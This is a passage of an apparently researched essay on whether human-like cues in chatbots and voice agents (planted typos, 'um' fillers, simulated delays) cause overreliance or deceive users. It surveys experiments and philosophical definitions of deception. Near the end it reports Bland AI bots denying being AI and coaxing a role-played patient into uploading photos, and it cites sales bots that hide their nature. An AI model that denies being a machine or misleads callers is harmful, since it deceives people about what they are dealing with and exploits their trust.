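The filler's position probably also affects what people infer. Jacka and colleagues put it at the start of the agent's turn, where a listener expects some planning. Kirkland and colleagues put most of theirs inside sentences, where speakers pause less often, according to Clark and Fox Tree, and where a long pause is more disruptive. Kirkland and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the location of a disfluency affected how confident or competent a speaker seemed. But the two experiments also differed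 in task, voice and length, so they cannot show that moving an "um" from the middle of a sentence to the start would remove its negative effect.

The evidence that frequency matters is clearer, at least for repetitions. Listeners rated the synthetic lecturer as more confident and competent with four repetitions than with eight, and repetitions lowered ratings of task-related competence more when accompanied by "um". The most hesitant clips contained eight instances of "um" in 30 to 40 seconds, about one every four or five seconds, which is more than twice the rate of fillers and other noises that Becca Caddy counted in ChatGPT's voice. A voice that says "um" once before a difficult answer might avoid most of the drop in ratings, but Kirkland and colleagues did not test such a low rate.

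Users might more easily forgive an "um" that fills a delay in live conversation, even if they would dislike it in a recording. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) points out that earlier research on delays in talking agents relied on scripted exchanges, hidden human operators or recordings. The experiments on competence have much the same weakness, since Kirkland and colleagues used finished clips and Jacka and colleagues used prepared lines. An "um" in a recorded lecture wastes a little of the listener's time, but a voice assistant that says it while running a search fills a silence in which the user might otherwise think the call had dropped.

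## Do these cues make people rely on a system more than they should?

Researchers can't tell from trust ratings alone whether typos, delays and fillers make people rely on a system too much, because the ratings don't record what people did with the system's answers or which of those answers were right.

Suppose a cue raises average trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The increase improves calibration if people had been underrating a very accurate system, but may worsen it if the system is often wrong. The ratings would look the same in both cases, and nobody knows what percentage of right answers would justify a 5.5.

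*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, distinguishes overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. People rely on a system appropriately when they can tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly. An experiment on overreliance therefore has to compare how often people accept each kind.

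Some experiments ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Adjust for Trust* (Swaroop, 2025) uses the "switch rate", which is how often people change to the AI's answer after first choosing a different one. This leaves out cases where someone would have given the same answer anyway.

### A worked example

A hypothetical system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users either accept an answer or ignore it and work out their own, which is right 60% of the time. The designers then add a cue, such as a corrected typo, without changing the answers.

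| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 17 (85%) |
| Questions users work out themselves | 28 | 7 |
| Questions they get right that way | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| Correct final answers | 80.8 | 80.2 |

With the cue, overreliance rises from 40% to 85%, but final accuracy barely changes. Users accept 12 more right answers, but they would have got 7.2 of those right on their own, so they gain 4.8 correct answers. They also accept 9 more wrong answers, which loses them 5.4 correct answers they would have worked out themselves. The net effect is a loss of 0.6 correct answers.

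The effect on final accuracy depends on how much users know. The same cue would lower accuracy from 89.2% to 82.3% for experts who get 90% right on their own, but raise it from 72.4% to 78.1% for beginners who get 30% right. Overreliance would increase just as much in both groups. If researchers measured only final accuracy, they could find the cue harmful, harmless or helpful, depending on who took part.

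Final accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Without the cue, 8 of the 19.2 errors in the final answers come from the system, compared with 17 of 19.8 with it. This shift matters if the system's mistakes are more dangerous than those people make on their own, or if thousands of users copy the same mistake.

People can accept more wrong answers because they have become worse at spotting them or because they have become more willing to accept any answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment comparing four ways of presenting AI advice, shows why the distinction matters. The simplest version gave a single recommendation, while the fullest added explanations and separate advice based on each type of data. People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of decisions with the simplest version and 66.9% with the fullest.

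People followed the AI more often but got no better at telling right advice from wrong. Following it helped them because the AI was usually right, so the result looks like better judgement. Across the experiment, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. If the four groups were about the same size, these figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time and that people followed about 61% of its wrong advice.

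A planted typo appears whether the answer is right or wrong, so users can't use it to judge which answers to doubt. It could make users more or less willing to accept every answer. It could also change how carefully they think or whether they look things up, which might make them better or worse at spotting errors.

### Friendly chatbots that give wrong answers

An experiment can show that a simulated imperfection causes overreliance only if it changes that cue alone, records what people do, and includes both right and wrong answers. Bluvstein and colleagues changed only the typos, but their chatbot never gave bad advice. The experiments that do include wrong answers have mostly tested friendliness or conversational style.

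In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. The researchers also varied how people could check the answer. Some had no way to check it, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had an optional button for checking it, and some had to click such a button before continuing. This made eight groups of about 60 people each, if they were equal in size.

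People trusted the more conversational assistant more, even though everything it told them was wrong. It claimed, for example, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar explain the higher trust with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. People were less likely to make this assumption about the more conversational assistant.

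The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, which nearly half did when clicking was optional. Those who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, but this can't apply to the group that was required to click.

The experiment shows that style can make false information more believable, but it tested a conversational style, which isn't an imperfection. It also didn't measure reliance, because participants rated the assistant's credibility and had no decision to make. The assistant gave no true answers for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false.

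Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) came closer to testing over-reliance in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong, and the wrong ones were common errors from search results. Participants could also search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

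The chatbot had a neutral version and a warm version. To make the warm version, the researchers had a language model rewrite the neutral answers to begin with "Amazing question!" and include emojis and emotional words, without changing the facts.

When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer as people using the neutral version (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to overreliance. But when the chatbot was right, the odds of choosing its answer were also about 1.9 times as high with the warm version, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). The two estimates are almost the same, so warmth probably made people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than worse at spotting its mistakes. Warmth made no significant difference to how many questions people got right.

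Trust followed a similar pattern. People who said they trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. This helped them on some questions and hurt them on others, and trust was almost unrelated to accuracy across all six. The results match Swaroop's prediction that people with high trust accept more wrong recommendations and people with low trust reject more right ones. However, the results are correlations, and participants rated their trust after answering the questions.

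Warmth did not significantly affect whether people looked at other sources. That seemed to depend mostly on habit, since 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 did so for none. Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, because they took this as a sign of low effort. But quickly accepting everything a chatbot says is a clear example of overreliance, so the experiment may understate how common it is.

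### Trust games and secondhand clothes

Two larger or more realistic studies did include a simulated imperfection, a change in response speed, and also recorded behaviour. Neither tested wrong answers.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics. All of them knew they were talking to an AI system. One version had a human name and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies as a person might. Another looked like a machine but was warm and empathetic. The remaining versions had both sets of features or neither.

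People rated the version with both sets of features 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither, and they sent it more messages. They then played a trust game in which they could give the chatbot between 0 and 100 points, and it might or might not give something back. The points had real value to the participants.

Participants entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions of the chatbot. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out a difference of 0.2 or more between any two versions. One version combined varied response speed with a name and informal writing, but no added warmth, and it did not make people more generous either.

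The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased the trust people reported, while in Japan the humanlike version without added warmth reduced it. But each country had only about 100 people per version, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They made 108 estimates, covering three humanlike versions, six outcomes and six countries. About five would be statistically significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere.

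A trust game tests whether people expect a partner to treat them fairly, whereas someone who follows medical advice has to believe that the advice is correct. The chatbot's humanlike features did not significantly change how competent or intelligent it seemed, which is some reason to expect that they wouldn't have made people believe its answers more. But a chat about food gives people little reason to think about accuracy.

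*Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020) studied real customers of an American shop that buys used maternity clothes. In late 2018, a chatbot on the shop's Facebook page asked customers what they had to sell, made a cash offer, and asked those who accepted for their name, address and phone number to produce a shipping label.

For each customer, the researchers gave the chatbot a random combination of three features: a joke, a delay based on a typing speed of 70 words a minute, and a set of human touches such as a name, casual language, read receipts and a typing indicator. They also varied the offer slightly around the shop's usual $3.50 per item.

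Only 2.6% of customers completed the sale when the chatbot had none of these features. The rate was 10.8 percentage points higher when it had all three. But only about 27 of the 323 customers completed a sale, so a few different decisions could have changed the result considerably. In a second experiment with 546 customers, the human touches alone raised the rate by about 5 points, but the researchers did not test the delay again.

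The delay probably contributed little to the increase in sales. *Effects of 'Humanizing' Chatbots* (Schanke, 2020), a supplement to the study, estimates the average effect of each feature separately. It puts the delay's effect on the completion rate at −1.2 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and the joke's at +6.7. The joke's effect is hard to interpret because customers who didn't get one waited five seconds while the chatbot supposedly added up its estimate, so the benefit may have come partly from avoiding that pause.

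Customers were more sensitive to the price offered when the chatbot delayed its replies than when it replied at once. Schanke and colleagues suggest that people start to think about fairness or to negotiate when a chatbot seems more human. The extra time to consider the offer could also have had this effect. Under either explanation, customers seem to have examined the offer more closely rather than accepting it on trust.

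The study can't show whether customers relied on the chatbot too much, because a cash offer isn't right or wrong in the way a factual answer is. A low offer may have been worth rejecting for one customer and worth accepting for another who wanted to clear out a wardrobe.

### Could a visible slip make people more careful?

Designers usually add imperfections to make a system more appealing, but a slip could also remind people that the system makes mistakes and make them less willing to accept what it says. Some evidence supports the first step. Readers trust misspelled health information less, and the synthetic lecturer that said "um" seemed less competent. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a review, describes research in which delays combined with fillers made listeners think a talking system was less certain of its answers. It also suggests that fillers might serve as a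 safeguard when a system could give inappropriate advice, for example about medicine.

None of this research recorded whether people then checked the answers, but a study by Yazan and colleagues suggests what might happen if they did. After each question, participants rated how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. Those who thought a question was too hard for it were more likely to visit ordinary websites and much less likely to agree with the chatbot. They agreed less with both its right and its wrong answers, so they were more accurate when it was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Visiting ordinary websites was not associated with more correct answers, though consulting another AI source was.

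A typo that made people doubt the chatbot in general would probably have a similar effect. In the worked example, this would be like moving from the right-hand column to the left. Overreliance would fall from 85% to 40%, but users would get only 0.6 more answers right per 100. Beginners would do worse, because they would reject correct answers and replace them with wrong ones of their own.

Users' doubt is more useful when it concerns the answers most likely to be wrong. A system can direct users to those answers by stating its uncertainty, if that uncertainty is accurate. A planted typo doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong, and it might even distract users from real errors. Someone who notices "helo" may look for more spelling mistakes and miss a wrong date.

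Designers also have a reason to avoid the slips that would make people most careful. An uncorrected misspelling in a bank's chatbot might lead customers to check everything it tells them, but the bank would probably soon remove it. A corrected typo is more attractive commercially because it seems to make a chatbot warmer without making it look less competent, and it gives users less reason to check.

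### Delays that give people time to think

Waiting could reduce overreliance in a different way, by giving people time to form their own opinion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think before they accept a recommendation. One made people wait. As a group, the designs reduced overreliance significantly more than showing people explanations of the AI's recommendations.

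The researchers also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A design can therefore improve people's decisions while lowering their trust ratings, which is another reason not to treat high ratings as the goal. The designs helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought, while others may have resented the work. Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

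*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) isolated the effect of speed. In a series of experiments, people did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm that was either good or bad, and either fast or slow. When the algorithm was slow, they followed the good one more and the bad one somewhat less. This is consistent with people getting better at judging the system, since a change in their general willingness to follow advice, like the one warmth seems to have caused, would have shifted their reliance on both algorithms in the same direction.

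Interviews suggested that this happened because participants often used the wait to think about the task and compare how they and the algorithm had each reached an estimate. They could do this because they had something to judge for themselves. People waiting for a chatbot to write a slogan have nothing to compare it with yet, which may be one reason why Tan and colleagues found that longer delays didn't change how often people copied the text. Likewise, when Efendić and colleagues showed people slow and fast predictions of football matches, nobody could work out the results in advance.

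Park's study comes closest to meeting the three tests. It varied only the delay, recorded how people used the advice, and included bad advice. But the tasks were not conversations, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot that simulates typing. People also saw either a good algorithm or a bad one, so the study didn't test whether they would notice an occasional mistake by a system that is usually right. The effect was also weaker for bad advice, which matters most for overreliance, than for good advice.

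Taking more time doesn't always improve judgement. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. People who faced higher stakes tended to take longer but still followed wrong advice more often, though that last difference was not statistically significant. Participants chose how long to take, and they may have spent longer on the questions they found hardest.

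What people think about may matter more than how long they think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested different prompts on people checking AI-generated plans and drafts. Those given a prompt about assumptions missed errors least often, and those given a "what if" prompt missed them most often. The difference was statistically significant but fairly small.

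A delay meant to encourage thought doesn't have to look human. A designer could show a progress bar, or a message asking users to make their own estimate before the answer appears. A typing indicator would take just as long but give users no hint that they could use the wait to think.

### What a better experiment would look like

None of these studies varied only a typo, a filler or a human-like delay while mixing right answers with wrong ones and recording which answers people accepted. So it is still unknown whether simulated imperfections cause overreliance. The experiments on friendly chatbots give some reason to worry that they do, while Park's results suggest that at least some delays could reduce overreliance.

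An experiment that could answer this question wouldn't be very hard to run. A chatbot could answer 20 factual questions, 15 of them correctly, in the same words for every participant. One version would have no imperfections, a second would make and correct typos, and a third would pause while showing a typing indicator. A fourth would pause for just as long while showing a progress bar, to separate the effect of seeming human from the effect of having time to think. The typos and pauses would be equally common with right and wrong answers, so that participants couldn't use them to spot the errors.

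Participants would earn money for each correct final answer and could look things up. The researchers would record what participants checked and which answers they accepted, and would ask about trust and humanness only at the end to avoid making people suspicious. A separate group would answer without a chatbot, to show how much people knew on their own. If a typo raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it would have made people more compliant. If it raised acceptance of wrong answers more, it would also have made them worse at spotting errors.

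If each person saw one wrong answer, the experiment would need nearly 400 people for each version of the chatbot to have a good chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from 40% to 50%. Showing each person five wrong answers would reduce that number, but by less than a factor of five, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next.

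## Is it deception if people are told they are talking to a machine?

Simulated imperfections could deceive people about what they are talking to even if no one follows bad advice as a result. A receptionist can correctly book an appointment for an AI caller while believing the caller is a person. Whether the AI's designers have deceived the receptionist depends partly on what deception is, which philosophers disagree about.

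### What counts as deception

A simple dictionary definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains why many philosophers find this too broad. It would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as deceptive, along with anyone who passes on an honest mistake. Under the stricter traditional definition in philosophy, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The deceiver has to succeed, so a liar whom nobody believes has lied without deceiving anyone.

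People can deceive without saying anything false, for example by packing a bag as if for a holiday, wearing a wedding ring when they aren't married, or faking an accent. The fake accent is the closest parallel to Angela's "helo" and "*help". Neither message is a false statement about Angela, but together they look like evidence that a person is typing. If a company planted them so that customers would mistake its chatbot for an employee, it would be deceiving every customer who made that mistake.

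Some philosophers think deception can be unintentional, and Amanda and Noel Sharkey defend this view for robots in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021). They focus on the person who holds the false belief rather than whoever caused it. They point out that the viceroy butterfly has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible, although nobody set out to fool the birds. They also cite the baby dolls that carers give to people with dementia. Some of these people come to believe that the doll is a real baby and try to feed it, though its makers designed it as a child's toy. On this looser definition, a design is deceptive if it actually misleads someone, even if nobody intended it to.

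Under either definition, a false belief is different from ignorance. In the encyclopedia's example, not knowing the capital of Estonia isn't the same as thinking it is Riga. If a plain online form never mentions whether a person will read the answers, users may have no opinion about it. Adding typos and a typing indicator gives them a reason to believe, wrongly, that a person will.

### The argument against human-like cues

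The argument that simulated imperfections wrongly deceive people has four premises:

1. The cue suggests that a human is speaking or typing.
2. The designers know that it does.
3. Some users come to believe it.
4. Those users have an interest in not being misled about it.

If all four are true, the designers have misled people who have good reason to object, which is enough for deception in the looser sense. The traditional definition also requires intention, and knowing that something will happen isn't the same as intending it. A doctor who prescribes an allergy tablet may know it will make the patient drowsy without wanting that.

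Human-like cues often suggest a human. Corrected typos made Angela seem more human, and interrogators in Turing tests cited spelling mistakes as a reason for thinking a witness was a person. But Laura's uncorrected typos had the opposite effect, and one of Zhou and Hu's participants mistook planted edits for a language model's drafts. So this premise needs checking for each cue and setting.

Designers who add a cue by hand usually know what it suggests, because that is why they chose it. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, use "anthropomimesis" for developers designing human-like features into a robot and "anthropomorphism" for users perceiving human-like qualities in it. The first term places responsibility with the developer, and the second with the user.

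Responsibility is less clear when nobody chose the feature. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) describes earlier work that contrasts deliberate cues, such as typing icons, with by-products of training on human conversations, such as emotive language. An "um" that a speech model learned from recordings may be such a by-product. Still, a company hears its product before releasing it. If it discovers that people mistake the voice for a person and releases it unchanged, it knowingly allows the mistake, even if it doesn't intend it.

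Designers can reply that they add these cues to make conversation easier, not to fool anyone. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) takes a similar position, arguing that research on human-like language models has focused on overtrust and deception, and that designers should treat human-likeness as something they can adjust to support users' goals.

One way to test this reply is to ask whether the cue would still be useful if every user knew the system was a machine. A "mhmm" that shows ChatGPT is listening would be, because people who talk to ChatGPT already know it is a machine. An "um" that fills a silence while the system searches would also still be useful. A planted typo would be much less useful. In Bluvstein and colleagues' third study, about 60% of its effect on perceived humanness disappeared when participants knew Angela was a chatbot. A company that used corrected typos only where it hid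 the chatbot's identity could hardly claim that the false impression was a side effect.

### Do people believe it?

People can mistake a machine for a person, particularly when they hear only a voice, as Bhatti and colleagues' listeners did with most of the synthetic clips. The recordings of Google Duplex are weaker evidence than they seem. Natale (2021) reports in *Deceitful Media*, a history of AI and deception, that some critics suspected Google of doctoring the demonstration. They noticed that the businesses never gave their names, the calls had no background noise, and nobody asked for a contact number.

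Telling people that a chatbot is human doesn't always convince them. In *An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust*, Elson, Derrick and Merino (2021) had 48 American students rank items by how useful they would be for survival, first in a desert and then on a reef. A chatbot gave the students advice. The researchers told them it was a human survival expert, but only 14 believed this.

Nine of the doubters were suspicious because the partner replied too fast. Others thought an expert was unlikely to be available whenever they took part, which for one student was 7:30 on a Sunday evening. When asked how the partner could seem less like a chatbot, one recommended "jokes or mistakes". Without being prompted about typos or delays, these students described the imperfections that might have made the lie more convincing.

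After the study's second task, the students who thought their partner was human gave it an average trust score of 4.14, compared with 3.60 among those who didn't. Elson and colleagues conclude that people trust a partner more when they perceive it as human. But the students' own beliefs determined which group they were in, and trusting people may be more likely to believe what researchers tell them.

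The comparison has a further problem, because the trust questionnaire included items about deceptiveness and suspicion. Students who had seen through the story had good reason to answer these unfavourably, whatever they thought of machines in general. Elson and colleagues acknowledge that feeling deceived may have affected trust. The gap of 0.54 points could therefore reflect trust lost among students who saw through the story as much as trust gained among those who believed it.

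### What do people lose by not knowing?

Sales calls provide the clearest evidence that people care whether a caller is a human or a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers who received calls from either a chatbot or a human worker, and varied whether and when customers learned that the caller was a chatbot. The customers were from a financial services company, according to the publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*.

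When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation reduced the purchase rate by more than 79.7%, to about a fifth below that of inexperienced workers.

Roughly four in five of the chatbot's sales therefore depended on customers not knowing at the start that the caller was a machine. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in sales to a bias against machines. Customers who knew were curt, and they thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic even though it was objectively competent. Some people may reasonably prefer not to give their time to an unsolicited call from a machine, however good it is at selling, though a company could argue that they miss a good deal because of a prejudice. In the experiment, the information changed what people chose to do,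 which is strong evidence that they had an interest in having it.

Telling customers later that they were talking to a machine reduced the loss of sales. This helps the company but protects customers less, because by then they have heard at least part of the sales pitch under a false impression. Disclosure after the purchase can't affect the decision unless the customer can cancel.

A second experiment suggests that people can sometimes benefit from not knowing they are dealing with a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if they cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain in the short run by exploiting a cooperative partner.

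About half the participants played at least 50 rounds with a human, and the rest played as many with a bot. The researchers told some people in each group the truth about their partner and told others the opposite. This separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of people's beliefs about the partner, which an ordinary comparison of humans and chatbots can't do.

Across both labels, people cooperated with the bot 46% of the time, compared with 41% for human partners. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, even when that partner was a person. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues estimated that disclosure reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the bot's advantage. The difference wasn't significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before, and lasted for the rest of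 the 50 rounds.

The researchers told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These participants behaved much like those who had learned only that it was a bot.

People who cooperated more also earned more, so those who believed their bot partner was human probably earned more on average than those who knew it was a bot. This is the best evidence against the premise that people have an interest in not being misled, at least if that interest is financial. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues still argue that the people who deal with the machines, rather than the designers, must decide whether such deception is acceptable, because deciding for them would violate their autonomy and dignity.

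A machine can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. The researchers therefore suggest that people might agree on a general policy in advance, and compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. The comparison isn't very close, because the jury knows that it doesn't know who is playing, while a person on the phone to a machine that says "um" is likely to believe it is human. If everyone knew about such a policy, they would also know that any friendly stranger might be a bot, which could remove some of the extra cooperation the policy was meant to protect.

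Both experiments predate the widespread use of language models. Luo and colleagues found that customers with experience of AI reacted less badly to disclosure, so the penalty may be smaller now. Recent experiments offer only indirect evidence, because in many of them the researchers tell every participant about the AI. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants knew in 2025 that they were chatting with an AI system, and so did the people who tested Liao and Sundar's health assistant in 2026. Neither study had a group that didn't know, so neither can show the effect of disclosure.

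Human-like style can still affect people after disclosure. It made Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' chatbot seem more human, and it made the false health information in Liao and Sundar's study more believable.

### Can someone who knows still be deceived?

People who are told they are talking to a machine don't seem to be deceived, at least about what the system is. The participants who learned that Angela was a chatbot didn't believe that a person was typing, so the typo can't have deceived them about that, however human it made Angela seem. Similarly, a film can frighten people who know they are in a cinema, and we don't usually call that fraud.

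Natale thinks this way of drawing the line misses "banal deception," his term for the ordinary effects that designers build into a technology and that users take for granted. Banal deception is also useful to the people it affects. It lets them imagine a personality behind a voice, and they may join in deliberately. Some users, for example, wish their voice assistant goodnight although they know it doesn't sleep. Natale prefers the word "deception" to "illusion" because it implies that someone worked to produce the effect.

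In *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (2024), Natale presents the concept as an alternative to theories that treat deception as a failure of communication. Narwane and colleagues (2026) apply it to generative AI chatbots, whose effects, in their view, emerge through routine use rather than separate acts of manipulation. Becca Caddy's experience with ChatGPT's voice fits this description, since she grew more open with it though she never thought a person was there.

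Natale's concept is useful for describing such effects, but "deception" seems the wrong word for many of them. A person who says goodnight to a smart speaker may hold no false belief. Natale anticipates the complaint that his concept makes deception indistinguishable from normal perception, and replies that a wide range of cases share common features. Still, he judges each case by its consequences. He writes that a companion chatbot that stirs warm feelings may be harmless, but less so if its maker uses those feelings to influence the user's politics. This seems right, and would still be right if we called the warm feelings an influence rather than a deception.

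A stronger reason for thinking that disclosure isn't enough is that users can have false beliefs about other things. The philosopher John Danaher separates several of these. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, defines robotic deception as a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to it and serves some further purpose, either the robot's own or someone else's. He sorts it by what the signal is about:

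- External state deception concerns the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates a patient's illness to sell treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as affection.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that it has. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

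Danaher argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. We can't look inside other people either, so we judge their feelings by their behaviour. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, he thinks that person is entitled to treat the care as genuine. He calls this ethical behaviourism, and presents it as a claim about what evidence can justify our beliefs, not about what feelings are. The sociologist Sherry Turkle holds the opposite view, that simulated feeling is never feeling.

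Even someone who accepts Danaher's argument needn't extend it to a planted "um". He requires the behaviour to be complete and consistent, and says that painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see. A hesitation suggests that the speaker is looking for a word, but if the system answers just as well with the hesitations switched off, they are more like the painted eyes. The argument also concerns mental states, and being human isn't one. A machine that behaved kindly for years might deserve to be called kind, but it still wouldn't have fingers that could slip and cause a typo.

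Simulated imperfections such as planted delays and typos also fit the description of hidden state deception, because they hide a chatbot's ability to answer at once or spell perfectly. These hidden abilities are mostly harmless. Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and describes it as a form of betrayal, though few people would feel betrayed to learn that a chatbot had delayed its reply. He also thinks that its wrongness depends on the motive.

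People who are told they are talking to a machine might still be misled about what else it can do. Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, develop the idea of dishonest anthropomorphism, in which human-like features give a misleading impression of a machine. As Danaher summarises their argument, human features automatically lead people to expect human behaviour and limits, so they fail to protect themselves from abilities that no person has. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people.

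Someone who hears a hesitant voice on the telephone say "um, let me just write that down" will probably imagine a notepad, when the system may be keeping a full recording. It isn't always clear how a company stores such data, whether it uses the data to improve its systems, or who else receives it. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, raised this kind of question about an AI assistant that made cold calls for real estate businesses. Hearing "I'm an AI assistant" doesn't tell people how their data is handled, though it may prompt them to ask.

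People who are told they are talking to a machine can still misunderstand how it works. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, all the participants knew they were using an AI assistant, yet some took a deliberately added delay as a sign that it was thinking.

### When nobody tells the user

If a company adds human-like slips, doesn't tell people they are talking to a machine, and wants them to think it is a person, it deceives them in the traditional sense. If it merely knows that some will think so, only the looser definition clearly applies. The distinction affects how much we blame the company, but it makes little difference to the person on the phone.

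Some of these cases can count as wrongful deception even under a narrow definition. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper call a robot deceptive only if it is intentionally designed to make people believe it is a real human or animal. They consider the deception wrong only if it manipulates people in the deceiver's own interest. Few robots meet the first condition, because people can see that they are robots. An automated voice on the phone meets it much more easily, and a company meets the second if, to sell more, it hides the fact that customers are talking to a chatbot.

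Duplex is harder to judge because a phone booking could benefit both sides. The salon gained a customer, and nothing suggests that the receptionist lost money. But the receptionist had no chance to decide how to treat a machine, and Google could have fixed that with one sentence at the start of the call. Some businesses might then have hung up, which would have been a drawback for Google and its users but would also have shown that those businesses cared whether the caller was a machine.

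Deceptive calls may also harm other people. ADM+S warns that people who can't tell human callers from machines may become suspicious of genuine calls or stop answering the phone. A single deceptive call that harms nobody directly can still contribute to this.

### When the user knows but the slips remain

If a system is clearly disclosed as a machine at the start, people who notice and understand the disclosure aren't deceived about what it is. Corrected typos from a declared chatbot may be pointless or irritating, but they don't make a competent adult believe that a person is typing. The people behind a disclosed system can still deceive users about its effort, abilities or handling of data, and each of these has to be judged separately.

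Disclosure doesn't protect everyone equally. Sharkey and Sharkey discuss the comparison between robots and magic shows, where the audience enjoys tricks it knows are tricks. They think the comparison fits people who understand robots reasonably well, but not very young children or older people with cognitive limitations. Someone with dementia may understand a disclosure but forget it ten minutes later, while the machine keeps saying "um". A reminder during the conversation would help more than a longer notice at the start.

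Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its likely harm to individuals and society, whatever the designers intended. One of their main concerns is that a machine's appearance and behaviour lead people to overestimate how well it understands the world, and then to give it decisions it can't handle. By this standard, an "um" from a machine that has identified itself is probably acceptable in a restaurant booking but deserves more scrutiny when the machine is advising a lonely person about medicine. But this argument holds only if such cues increase misplaced trust, which no experiment has yet established for typos or fillers.

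### When the system denies being a machine

In June 2024 Wired published tests of Bland AI, a company whose software makes and answers phone calls for businesses. According to VentureBeat, the tests showed that the company's bots could be programmed to deny being AI when asked directly. NDTV describes one demonstration in which a bot, role-playing a call to a fictional teenage patient, claimed to be human and persuaded the patient to upload photographs of moles on her thigh to shared cloud storage.

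Accounts of the tests differ on whether the bot had to be manipulated into lying. GZERO Media's *What is “human-washing”?* says Wired manipulated it. If a business can get the denial with an ordinary instruction, the business is lying to the people it calls and Bland AI has supplied the means. If testers have to coax the bot into it, the main failing is a weak safeguard. The tests involved no real patient, so no patient was deceived. They showed that the bot could lie, but not how often it had lied to the public.

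Role-play doesn't excuse such a denial, because someone who answers a call about their health hasn't agreed to a fiction. A person who sets up a role-play has agreed to one, as have the interrogators in a Turing test, who know that a witness may be a machine trying to fool them.

The defence that human-like cues ease conversation also fails here. A typing indicator might have several purposes, but when a machine says "I'm a real person" to someone who sincerely wants to know, the statement only serves to create a false belief. According to NDTV, Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, told Wired that such lies are unethical because people are "more likely to relax around a real human". The AI researcher Emily Dardaman calls the practice "human-washing". GZERO Media traces the term to an advertisement in which a start-up claimed "We're not AIs" while showing a deepfake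 of its chief executive.

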